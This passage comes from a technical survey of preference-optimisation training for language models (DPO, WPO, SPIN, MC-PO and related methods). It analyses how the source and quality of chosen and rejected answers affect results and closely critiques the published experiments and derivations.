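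The cap mattered less. Uncapped ratios worked equally well under the default settings, but with more failures in the data and a much looser limit on the size of each update, they raised the share of malformed solutions from 12 percent for the starting model to 31 percent, while TOPR still improved on that model.

All these failures came from an earlier version of the same model. The experiments show that old failures can be useful if their influence fades as the model stops making them, but the experiments do not test mistakes written by a teacher.

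### Giving failures less weight

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) changes the baseline instead of using an importance ratio. Suppose two of eight sampled answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The average reward is −0.5, so the correct answers have an advantage of 1.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes these to 1.6 and −0.4. This makes a difference on average with old samples but not with fresh ones, where pushing every sampled answer up by the same amount cancels out.

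For a softmax policy with a separate score for each answer, the score of answer $y$ changes in proportion to

$$\mu(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big) \;-\; \big(V^\mu - V\big)\,\pi_\theta(y)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward, $V$ the baseline and $V^\mu$ the average reward of the policy that generated the data. If the baseline is below that average, the second term holds back answers that are already probable. Arnal and colleagues proved that training then settles on a range of answers with an average reward at least as high as before. If the baseline is above the average, the second term changes sign and boosts whatever is already probable, just as lowering the 20-dollar answer boosted the 96. Once the baseline reaches the average, the policy generally ends up giving a single answer, which need not be the best one.

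The change was also abrupt in language models. Arnal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH and updated the copy that generated the answers only every 250 steps. All seven runs that used the average reward as the baseline collapsed, whereas a baseline 0.1 lower kept training stable. Lowering it much further slowed improvement, which suggests that the failures were still useful. Arnal and colleagues' explanation is that a model has less to learn from another model's failures because it might never have produced them. In their experiments, however, the other model was an earlier version of the one being trained.

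The lower baseline may also work for a reason unrelated to failures. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that it amounts to ordinary REINFORCE plus a term that imitates all of the older policy's answers, good and bad. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) describes this term as keeping the policy close to what the data cover. On seven mathematics benchmarks, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports an average of 48.4 percent for the method and 46.4 percent for GRPO, though the method did worse than GRPO on three of the seven, all sets of competition problems.

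TOPR worked best with most of the weight on failures, while Arnal and colleagues had to push against failures more weakly than they pushed towards successes. The importance ratio probably explains the difference. In TOPR, it reduces the pressure on each failure as that failure becomes rarer, whereas without the ratio the pressure does not ease. TOPR can therefore train safely on a large share of failures.

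### The rejected half over a whole training run

The squeezing effect describes a single training step, and the results of many steps can differ. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) separated the two halves of the DPO update across entire runs. They trained a model on pairs from UltraFeedback, a fixed public collection, and recorded the finished model's answers to new prompts. Then, for each saved intermediate version, they calculated whether raising the probability of the chosen answers, or lowering that of the rejected ones, would move the model towards those final answers.

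On new prompts from the same collection, the chosen half accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers, and the rejected half did not clearly move it towards them. On prompts from a different collection, the chosen half moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the rejected half moved it away. Later, the movement towards those answers came from the rejected half. Wang and colleagues suggest that lowering the probability of rejected answers may therefore help DPO generalise to prompts unlike those in its training data.

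Moving towards the final answers isn't necessarily an improvement, so they also removed each half during the phase when it pulled the model away from those answers. Win rates fell both when they dropped the rejected half early and when they dropped the chosen half late. So the rejected half was useful even while it pulled away from the final answers, perhaps because it kept the model from fitting the chosen answers too closely. The ablations are stronger evidence that the rejected half helps DPO than they are for the specific account of generalisation, which rests on the gradient calculations.

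Wang and colleagues also tried gradually shifting weight from the chosen half to the rejected half, which beat ordinary DPO on every model they tested. This fits the early ablation only if a reduced penalty on rejected answers is enough at the start. In PPO and GRPO, which sample from the current model, the rejected half instead opposed the pull of the successful answers throughout. These methods differ from DPO in many other ways, so the source of the failures may not be the cause. But the DPO results show that failures from a fixed collection can contribute to training, despite the squeezing they may cause at individual steps.

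## Changing the source of only the rejected answer

Rejected answers help DPO, but developers still have to decide where to get them. A direct test of the source would keep every prompt and chosen answer and replace only the rejected ones. Two studies from 2024 come closest to this. One gives more weight to pairs that the model might have written itself, and the other replaces the model's failures with those of a different model. Their results only partly agree.

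### Weighting pairs by their probability

Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, tried to make a fixed collection of pairs act more like fresh samples. Their method, weighted preference optimization (WPO), leaves the answers as they are and multiplies each pair's DPO loss by one weight for each answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[w(x, y_w)\, w(x, y_l)\, \log \sigma\big(\beta\, \Delta(y_w) - \beta\, \Delta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

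$$w(x, y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the model at that position. A typical sample from the current model therefore gets a weight near 1, and an answer the model would hardly ever write gets one near 0. Training treats the weights as constants.

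In the jacket example, the model gives 96 dollars a probability of 0.60, 100 dollars 0.30 and 20 dollars 0.01. The denominator is about 0.46, so the weights are 1.31, 0.65 and 0.02. A pair with 100 dollars as the chosen answer and 96 as the rejected one counts for 0.86. With 20 as the rejected answer, the pair counts for 0.014, one sixtieth as much.

Zhou and colleagues then removed one weight at a time. Weighting by only the rejected answer kept most of the gain over DPO, while weighting by only the chosen answer often did worse than unweighted DPO. They concluded that rejected answers should resemble the model's own output, and that this matters less for chosen answers.

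The result fits the distribution-shift explanation, but WPO samples no new failures. It only reweights existing pairs, which also changes how much each pair's prompt and chosen answer count. The prompts whose rejected answers are likely under the model may differ from the rest in other ways. The weight $w(x, y_l)$ also falls as the model learns to avoid a failure, so the pair loses influence, much as the importance ratio in TOPR reduces the influence of old failures. Some of the gain may come from this reduction, which would help regardless of the failure's source.

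*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that WPO's weights are not true importance weights, because they aren't divided by the answer's probability under the model that wrote it. Omitting this division is correct only if that model was equally likely to write any answer. Otherwise, the answers it favoured remain overrepresented. WPO still consistently beat DPO in the paper's experiments, so the weights can help even without reproducing fresh sampling.

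Zhou and colleagues also trained models on their own answers. Mistral-base did slightly better with the fixed collection, while Llama-3-Instruct did better with its own answers. A mixture of the model's own answers and answers from GPT-4 Turbo gave the best results. But the mixture also differed in the chosen answers, the grader and the number of prompts, so this result cannot show that mixing the sources of failures helps.

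WPO's advantage did not appear in a later test on speech. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained the speech model CosyVoice on pairs in which the rejected utterance came from the model and the chosen one was a recording of a person. The model got 3.87 percent of words wrong before training, 4.59 percent after DPO and 4.81 percent after WPO. Since the model had generated every rejected utterance, WPO's rejected-answer weight had little to correct. Two other losses, which score the chosen and rejected utterances separately, lowered the error rate to between 3.67 and 3.77 percent on the same kind of data, so whether the model's own failures helped depended on the loss.

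### Crossing the sources of both answers

*3D-Properties* varied the source of the chosen and rejected answers separately. Baichuan2-33B wrote eight answers to each problem in the MATH training set, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst, given the reference solution. Removing problems whose answers were all good or all bad left 5,826 pairs. The external chosen answers were the data set's written solutions, and the external rejected answers came from Qwen1.5-7B. This gives four combinations, each used for one pass of DPO.

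GPT-4 then graded the trained models' solutions to 2,000 MATH problems and 1,072 SuperCLUE-Math problems on a scale of 1 to 5. SuperCLUE-Math was not used in training. The table gives the percentage of solutions with full marks, averaged over both sets. Full marks require a correct answer and correct working.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 32.2 | 44.5 |
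| Baichuan | Baichuan | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Written solution | Baichuan | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Baichuan | Qwen | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Written solution | Qwen | 26.8 | 46.6 |

When the chosen answer came from Baichuan, switching to Qwen's rejected answers lowered the 13B model's score by 8.8 points and the 33B model's by 3.0. With written solutions as chosen answers, the same switch lowered the 13B model's score by 6.0 points but raised the 33B model's by 2.4.

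Only the 13B model's results clearly support WPO's conclusion that the source of the rejected answer matters more than the source of the chosen one. Compared with training on pairs written entirely by Baichuan, the 13B model lost 4.3 points when only the chosen answers were external and about twice that when only the rejected answers were. The 33B model lost almost the same amount in each case, 3.2 and 3.0 points. The paper concludes that any external data harms DPO, but the 33B model scored 2.1 points higher with fully external pairs than with no training.

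The effect also varies greatly between the test sets, which the averages don't show. The next table shows how many more points training on Baichuan's failures gained than training on Qwen's, with the same chosen answers. A solution counts as correct if GPT-4 gave it a score of 4 or 5.

| Model and chosen answer | MATH, full marks | MATH, correct | SuperCLUE, full marks | SuperCLUE, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
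| 13B, Baichuan | +3.6 | +1.6 | +11.6 | +7.6 |
| 13B, written solution | +1.6 | −0.1 | +8.4 | +8.9 |
| 33B, Baichuan | +1.7 | +0.2 | +5.4 | +1.7 |
| 33B, written solution | +0.6 | −1.5 | −8.0 | −6.8 |

Models trained on Baichuan's failures got full marks on MATH more often in all four comparisons, so the reversal in the 33B model's average comes from SuperCLUE. The source made almost no difference to how often the models' MATH answers were correct, and chance could explain all four gaps. The advantage on MATH was therefore mostly in how the models wrote out their solutions.

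The 13B averages need a further correction because they match the separate results only if the weights of the two test sets are swapped. The 33B averages match when every problem counts equally. With that weighting, the 13B model's losses from Qwen's failures are 6.4 and 4.0 points, not 8.8 and 6.0.

### Whose failures they were, and whether they were wrong

The 13B model, where the effect is largest, never trained on its own failures. *3D-Properties* reused the 33B model's answers for it, because the 13B model wrote too few good answers and both models had learned from the same data. The paper says the log probabilities confirm that the models are similar, but its own figures suggest otherwise. The 33B model gave its own failures a geometric mean probability of 0.70 per token, while the 13B model gave the same failures 0.39. They were nearly as unfamiliar to the 13B model as Qwen's failures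 were to the 33B model, which gave those about 0.32. The 13B result therefore compares two external sources, one of them closer to the model.

The two kinds of failure were also selected differently. GPT-4 chose each Baichuan failure as the worst of eight attempts, whereas *3D-Properties* describes no check that Qwen's answers were wrong. Even a weak model solves some problems, so some of Qwen's rejected answers may have been correct. Training would then make correct solutions less likely, which could make Qwen look like a worse source of failures than it would with verified mistakes.

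Style may explain part of the 33B result. In the two combinations that worked best, the chosen and rejected answers were about equally familiar to the model. One combination took both answers from Baichuan, and the other paired written solutions with Qwen's answers, both of which were unfamiliar. In the other two combinations, one answer was much more familiar than the other, so DPO could separate them by style alone. The 13B results do not follow this pattern, however, since the fully external pairs did worst.

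### Does the gradient explode?

*3D-Properties* offers a theory of why external failures should do more damage. Write $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and $w$ for the weight in the DPO gradient. The derivatives of the loss for one pair are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi^-} = \frac{\beta w}{\pi^-}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\beta w}{\pi^+}$$

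As $\pi^-$ approaches zero, $w$ shrinks in proportion to $(\pi^-)^\beta$. Since $\beta$ is below 1, dividing by $\pi^-$ more than offsets this shrinkage, so the derivative with respect to $\pi^-$ grows without limit while the derivative with respect to $\pi^+$ goes to zero. The paper infers that DPO increasingly suppresses the rejected answer and stops controlling the probability of the chosen one, so probability moves to answers outside the data. An external failure starts out less likely, so it should reach this stage sooner.

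But training adjusts parameters, and probabilities change only as a result. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta \pi^- = \pi^-\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi^-$, and the factor $\pi^-$ cancels the division:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi^-} = \beta w, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi^+} = -\beta w$$

The derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size and never exceed $\beta$. For a rejected answer with a probability of one in a million, $\beta = 0.1$ and $w = 0.5$, the derivative is 50,000 with respect to the probability but 0.05 with respect to its logarithm. The appendix of *3D-Properties* reaches much the same conclusion for the scores of single tokens, where the gradients from the two answers have the same scale. The paper's plot of exploding gradients in a real training run does not support the argument, because it uses derivatives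 with respect to probability, which become large when $\pi^-$ is tiny.

External failures did worse in a small simulation. The network chooses among ten answers to each of four prompts. Answers that represent the model's own output start with a probability of 0.12, and those that represent external output start at 0.02. When both answers in each pair started out likely, the best answer reached a probability of about 0.6, with little loss to answers outside the data. However, the simulation repeats the same few pairs for up to 2,000 passes, while the language models were trained for only one. The squeezing effect can explain such a result without an exploding gradient.

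The theory also predicts that results get worse the faster the rejected answer's probability falls. Baichuan's own pairs had the slowest fall and the best scores, as predicted, but the other combinations did not follow this pattern. In the 13B model, Baichuan's failures paired with written solutions had the largest fall in log probability per token, 0.31, but the second-best score. In the 33B model, the log probability per token of Baichuan's and Qwen's failures fell by almost the same amount when paired with written solutions, 0.07 and 0.08, yet the scores differed by 2.4 points. Weakening the push against rejected answers by a fifth, on Baichuan's own pairs, raised full marks by only 0.2 points on MATH and 1.0 on SuperCLUE.

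### Choosing hard rejected answers

If several bad answers to a prompt are available, training can also choose among them as it goes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, derived such a method, MC-PO, from a statistical view of DPO. They fit the following distribution to good answers, where $\mu$ is the distribution that generates the candidates:

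$$p_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \mu(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The gradient of this fit raises the good answer and lowers the average answer drawn from $p_\theta$. Computing that average exactly would require going through every possible answer, so it has to be estimated from a few samples. DPO uses only one, the rejected answer. If the candidates come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1, then $p_\theta$ is the current policy, which is a reason to prefer the model's own output. But the derivation requires only that the rejected answer be a representative sample, not that it be bad.

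For each prompt, MC-PO samples the rejected answer from a set of candidates with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \Delta(y)}$. This favours candidates whose probability has risen most, or fallen least, since training began. Chen, Liu and colleagues call these hard negatives, but the model may be unlikely to give them. At the first step, $\Delta$ is zero for every candidate, so all are equally likely to be picked. Later, another model's answer can count as hard even if its probability is very small, provided training has not yet lowered it.

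The main tests used Nectar, a collection with seven ranked answers per prompt from various models. The top answer was always the chosen one, and the five lowest-ranked were the candidates for the rejected one. In a further test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated all the candidates. The table compares MC-PO with DPO trained on a randomly selected rejected answer. In Arena-Hard, as in AlpacaEval, a judge model compares answers with another model's.

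| Starting model | Candidates from | AlpacaEval, random | AlpacaEval, MC-PO | Arena-Hard, random | Arena-Hard, MC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-SFT | Various models | 25.1% | 30.9% | 42.0% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | Various models | 33.7% | 35.8% | 60.3% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The model itself | 64.2% | 66.9% | 75.9% | 76.7% |

The Mistral gains look large, but their size is uncertain because the random-choice results varied so much across three runs. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that selection helps less with a model's own answers because these are too alike. A comparison of the two Llama models supports this on Arena-Hard but not on AlpacaEval, where the gain from selection was slightly larger with the model's own answers.

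On Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, always using the easiest candidate as the rejected answer gave the worst and least stable results. Always using the hardest worked about as well as MC-PO when all five candidates were available. Pairing the chosen answer with every candidate took four times as long to train and scored 34.2 percent on AlpacaEval, below the 35.8 percent MC-PO reached by selecting among them.

A rejected answer can also be too similar to the chosen one. Chen, Liu and colleagues made rejected answers by swapping two tokens in each chosen answer, and DPO on these pairs reduced the AlpacaEval win rate to 1.1 percent. This is an extreme case of the problem Razin and colleagues described, in which lowering the probability of a rejected answer also lowers that of a very similar chosen one. When the corrupted answer was one of several candidates, the win rate was 29.0 percent if MC-PO picked the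 rejected answer and 23.6 percent if it was picked at random. In these comparisons, the choice of rejected answer mattered a great deal, even when every candidate came from outside the model.

### Tests from 2026

In the closest recent replication, *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) trained models to counsel clients who resist change, for example by insisting that their drinking is normal. A counsellor can fail by giving in or by pushing too hard. One set of failures came from a separate model that played a flawed counsellor, and another came from the model being trained. Training the model on its own failures changed its replies to clients. DPO on the separate model's failures alone did not, even though the trained model then favoured the chosen reply in about 80 percent of training pairs.

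The distribution-shift explanation predicts this lack of change, since the model already avoided the scripted mistakes. But a weak training signal can also leave behaviour unchanged, as happened in an early pilot with a lower learning rate and a single pass through the data.

The main experiment varied the type of failure but used the same pool of good replies. In samples from Qwen3-8B before training, 35 percent of replies pushed too hard and 8.5 percent gave in. After training against pushing with 527 pairs, a judge preferred the new replies to the original model's in 61 percent of comparisons on respect for the client's autonomy, but in only 40 percent on continuing to work toward the session's goal. Training against giving in, with 499 pairs, left both figures close to 50 percent. Training against the more common failure therefore changed the model's behaviour more, but part of that change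 was harmful.

The plausibility of the mistakes may matter too. In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026), the rejected answers were wrong options picked at random from medical exam questions. DPO scored 8 points below SFT on Phi-3-mini and 14 below on Qwen2.5-7B, but 7 points above it on Llama-3.2-3B, the model with the weakest prior knowledge. The paper's explanation is that arbitrary mistakes teach little to a model with stronger prior knowledge. It did not compare these mistakes with the models' own, so this remains a conjecture.

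## A better author's answer against the model's own

Developers can also build preference pairs by using an answer from a person or a stronger model as the chosen one and an answer from the model being trained as the rejected one. Often nobody checks whether the model's answer is bad. This method takes little work, because any SFT data set already contains the chosen answers and no grader has to compare the two. But on the jacket question, the model gives the correct answer of 100 dollars three times in ten, and training would treat each of those correct answers as a failure.

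### Self-play fine-tuning

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) repeats this recipe over several rounds, in a method called SPIN. In each round, the current model answers the prompts of an SFT data set. It then trains to prefer the data set's answers to its own, with a copy of itself from the start of the round as the reference model. The trained model writes the rejected answers for the next round. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which documents a training toolkit, describes the loss as identical to DPO's.

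Write $\pi_t$ for the model at the start of a round and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ for the distribution of the data set's answers. Chen and colleagues proved that if training finds the exact minimum of the loss, the next model is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

SPIN raises the probability of answers that are more common in the data than in the model's output. Once the two distributions match, nothing changes, so the data set limits what SPIN can achieve. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, therefore describes the method as adversarial imitation. With $\beta = 1$, a single perfect round would match the data. With the usual 0.1, the ratio between the two probabilities is raised to the power of 10. An answer twice as common in the data as in the model's output would then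 gain a factor of about 1,000 before normalisation, far more than the factor of 2 needed. Real training stops well short of the exact minimum, and Chen and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 5 for the last round.

They started from a version of Zephyr-7B already trained with SFT on UltraChat, a collection of conversations, and used 50,000 prompts from that collection. They call the chosen answers human, although OpenAI's models wrote UltraChat. The table gives the average over six benchmarks and the scores on two of them. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

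| Training | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 |
| SPIN, first round | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 |
| SPIN, second round | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 |
| SPIN, third round | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 |
| SPIN, fourth round | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs graded by GPT-4 | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 |

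Training for longer in the first round did not reach the second round's score. The chosen answers stayed the same between rounds, but fresh rejected answers may not explain the whole difference. A new round also resets the reference model, which allows the policy to move further, and from the second round on, half of the rejected answers were left over from the round before.

A later test did not show the same steady improvement. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran five rounds of SPIN on Mistral-7B, the pretrained model from which Zephyr was made. The average score on ten benchmarks went from 48.42 to 48.51, 47.82, 49.33, 48.61 and finally 48.57, while the GSM8K score fell from 37.68 to 34.70. They attribute this to the loss becoming constant as the model's answers approach the chosen ones, so that it no longer guides training. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) gives the same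 explanation.

This is true of a pair of identical answers, but not when the two distributions match and the individual answers differ. Averaged over all such pairs, the loss is lowest at the current model, which is where training should stay. But a finite sample contains chance differences between the answers, and fitting those may be closer to what goes wrong. SPACE, the paper's proposed alternative, also treats the model's unchecked answers as negatives, but it raises the probability of the data set's answers and lowers that of the model's in separate terms of the loss. It reached 52.43 after five rounds.

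### Why unchecked answers cancel out

If a model trains against everything it writes, the effects cancel on average. The average gradient of the log probability, over answers sampled from the current model, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

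The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. In the jacket example, 70 percent of the samples are wrong, and lowering any one of them raises the score of 100 dollars by 0.30. The other 30 percent are 100 dollars itself, and lowering that answer reduces its score by 0.70. The average change is $0.7 \times 0.30 - 0.3 \times 0.70 = 0$, and the other scores balance in the same way. Single steps still move the model, but these movements are only noise.

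A grader changes this by removing the correct answers. The sum then runs only over the set $W$ of wrong ones:

$$\sum_{y \in W} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_{y \in W} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of the model's total probability of failing. Training against the real failures therefore lowers the error rate and weights each mistake by how often the model makes it.

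The difference matters most when the model can already answer correctly in its own words. Suppose it answers "96 dollars" with probability 0.60, "100 dollars" with 0.30 and "a hundred dollars" with 0.10, and the teacher always writes "a hundred dollars". The table shows the probabilities after an average step of size one that raises the teacher's answer and lowers a sampled one, ignoring DPO's weight.

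| Rejected answer | 96 dollars | 100 dollars | A hundred dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Anything the model writes | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Only wrong answers | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Without grading, the result is exactly the same as SFT on the teacher's answer. Out of ten samples, on average six give pairs that train the model against a mistake, three give pairs that train it against its own correct wording, and one pairs the teacher's answer with itself and has no effect. A grader keeps only the six useful pairs. A developer who grades has to generate more answers to get the same number of pairs, but the model doesn't unlearn its own correct wording.

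### When DPO becomes imitation

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* extends the argument from a single step to the DPO loss. The chosen answers come from a fixed distribution $\pi^*$, and the current model writes a new rejected answer for every step. The weight $w$ in the DPO gradient is $\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' changes in log probability. For small $z$,

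$$\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} z$$

The constant one half multiplies both halves of the update. The rejected half then averages to zero, which leaves SFT on the chosen answers. The part with $z/4$ contributes a pull towards the reference model and slightly changes the strength of the imitation. Leaving out that last correction, the paper's Theorem 4.5 reads

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \Big( \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{SFT loss}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \Big)$$

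where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

The theorem assumes that the two answers to a prompt are independent draws, so it doesn't cover a grader that compares them and decides which to reject. It also assumes a small $\beta$, and many developers use values between 0.03 and 0.1. But $z$ has to be small too, and the log probability of a long answer can change by dozens during training. If the difference reaches −50 with $\beta = 0.1$, then $z$ is −5, where the true weight is 0.007 but the approximation gives −0.75. The theorem therefore describes early training better than later training.

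The model trained to test this was an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 that had been through SFT only. Each UltraFeedback prompt had five answers from other models, and a reward model ranked the answers from best to worst. The first three rows below are the paper's own comparison, and the last row comes from another of its experiments, which used the same chosen answers. AlpacaEval scores are corrected for answer length, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU tests broad knowledge.

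| Training | AlpacaEval | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 62.1 | 76.8 |
| SFT on the best answers | 35.8 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 61.6 | 79.5 |
| DPO, best against the model's fresh answers | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, best against the worst external answers | 36.5 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 80.4 |

SFT and DPO with fresh answers gave similar results, as the theorem predicts. DPO was slightly ahead on all five benchmarks, and on four of five with a second collection, Open Assistant 2, so the model's own answers may have added a little. External failures did better than the model's own answers on four of the five benchmarks with each collection. The chosen answers were the same for both kinds of rejected answer, so this is evidence against the idea that a model's own output always makes the better rejected answer. But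 the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of source, because a reward model had picked the external answers as the worst available, while the model's own answers were unchecked.

SPIN seems to contradict the theorem, since it raised Zephyr's average by five points where more SFT lowered it. The difference probably lies in the age of the rejected answers. In the first step of a round, every pair has a weight of one half, and the average step is exactly an SFT step. After that the rejected answers are stale, and the terms no longer cancel:

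$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = -\nabla_\theta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

Lowering the probability of the old answers therefore pushes the model away from what it was at the start of the round. Zephyr had already trained on the chosen answers, so imitating them again could add little, and this push may account for much of the gain. Chen and colleagues' SFT run doesn't show how much, because it made one pass over all 200,000 conversations, while SPIN made two passes per round over pairs built from 50,000 prompts.

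### Varying the quality of each answer

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also varied the quality of one answer in each pair while keeping the other fixed. The table shows AlpacaEval scores for UltraFeedback. The number after each label is the reward model's average score for answers of that rank.

| Rank of the answer that varies | Rejected varies, chosen is best | Chosen varies, rejected is worst |
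|---|---|---|
| Best (−0.93) | – | 36.5 |
| High (−3.22) | 33.6 | 30.9 |
| Medium (−4.18) | 34.2 | 26.7 |
| Low (−4.90) | 34.5 | 25.8 |
| Worst (−8.54) | 36.5 | – |

Improving the chosen answers added up to 10.7 points, while making the rejected answers worse added at most 2.9, although the rejected answers covered the wider range of reward scores. On Open Assistant 2, the spreads were 5.7 points for chosen answers and 1.7 for rejected ones. A further test changed the quality gap by replacing only the rejected answers, and AlpacaEval scores moved by 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other.

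The quality of the chosen answer mattered far more than the rejected one's. But all the answers came from other models, so these runs show little about the effect of where an answer comes from. Two rejected answers with the same reward score can differ greatly in how likely the model being trained is to give them.

The paper's last experiment did vary the source, by bringing in the model's own answers for some of the prompts.

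| Chosen answers | Share of prompts with own answers | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Better | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| Better | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Worse | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Worse | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Worse | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

With the better chosen answers, 10 percent added almost five points on AlpacaEval, and 20 percent added no more. The gain with the worse chosen answers may be even smaller than the table suggests, because the scores in the 0 percent row come from an earlier run on answers of low rank, while the reported quality of the chosen answers matches the medium rank, where the earlier run scored 26.7.

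The improvement should not be credited to the model's failures, because the model's answers could be either chosen or rejected, and any of its answers that were rejected were the best of eight attempts. The main text describes the added answers as rejected ones, but the appendix gives a different procedure. The starting model wrote eight answers per prompt, and the reward model kept the best. If that answer beat the original chosen answer, it became the new chosen answer and the old one became the rejected answer. Otherwise, it replaced the original rejected answer.

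### Telling the authors apart

In safety training, the recipe did substantially worse than the alternatives. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a collection of safety-related requests. They then tested the trained models on harmful requests from AdvBench and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the reply the worst of five harmfulness scores. The table shows the average attack success rate across the six models, where lower is better.

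| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people, from the collection | The model's own, unchecked | 56.5% |
| Larger open model's | The model's own, unchecked | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own, unchecked | 53.8% |
| Preferred by people, from the collection | Rejected by people, from the collection | 25.7% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the pool | 22.2% |
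| The model's own best | The model's own worst | 14.3% |

A reward model picked the best and worst answers in the last two rows. The paper gives no rates for the models before DPO, so the figures show which data gave worse results, but not whether any of it made a model less safe.

The detailed results hardly support the claim in the paper's abstract that data from several models improves general abilities. For every model, training on GPT-4o's answers paired with the model's own gave an average on five general benchmarks within one point of the averages from UltraFeedback's original pairs, which GPT-4 had graded, and from the model's own graded pairs. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, TruthfulQA was 11 points higher and MMLU 10 points lower than with the original pairs. These scores also come from separate training runs on UltraFeedback prompts, so no single model became both more capable and less safe.

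Comparing the two rows that use answers people preferred is close to a direct test of how the source of the rejected answers matters. Both rows use the same chosen answers. When the rejected answers came from the model itself instead of the collection, the attack success rate was 27 to 37 points higher for all six models.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. If one author wrote every chosen answer and another wrote every rejected one, a model can lower the loss by learning to tell the authors apart, without learning anything about safety. The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones, but it fell slowly with the model's own graded pairs.

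The theory in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows how the shortcut could work. If chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, DPO in effect rewards an answer by

$$r(y \mid x) = \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}$$

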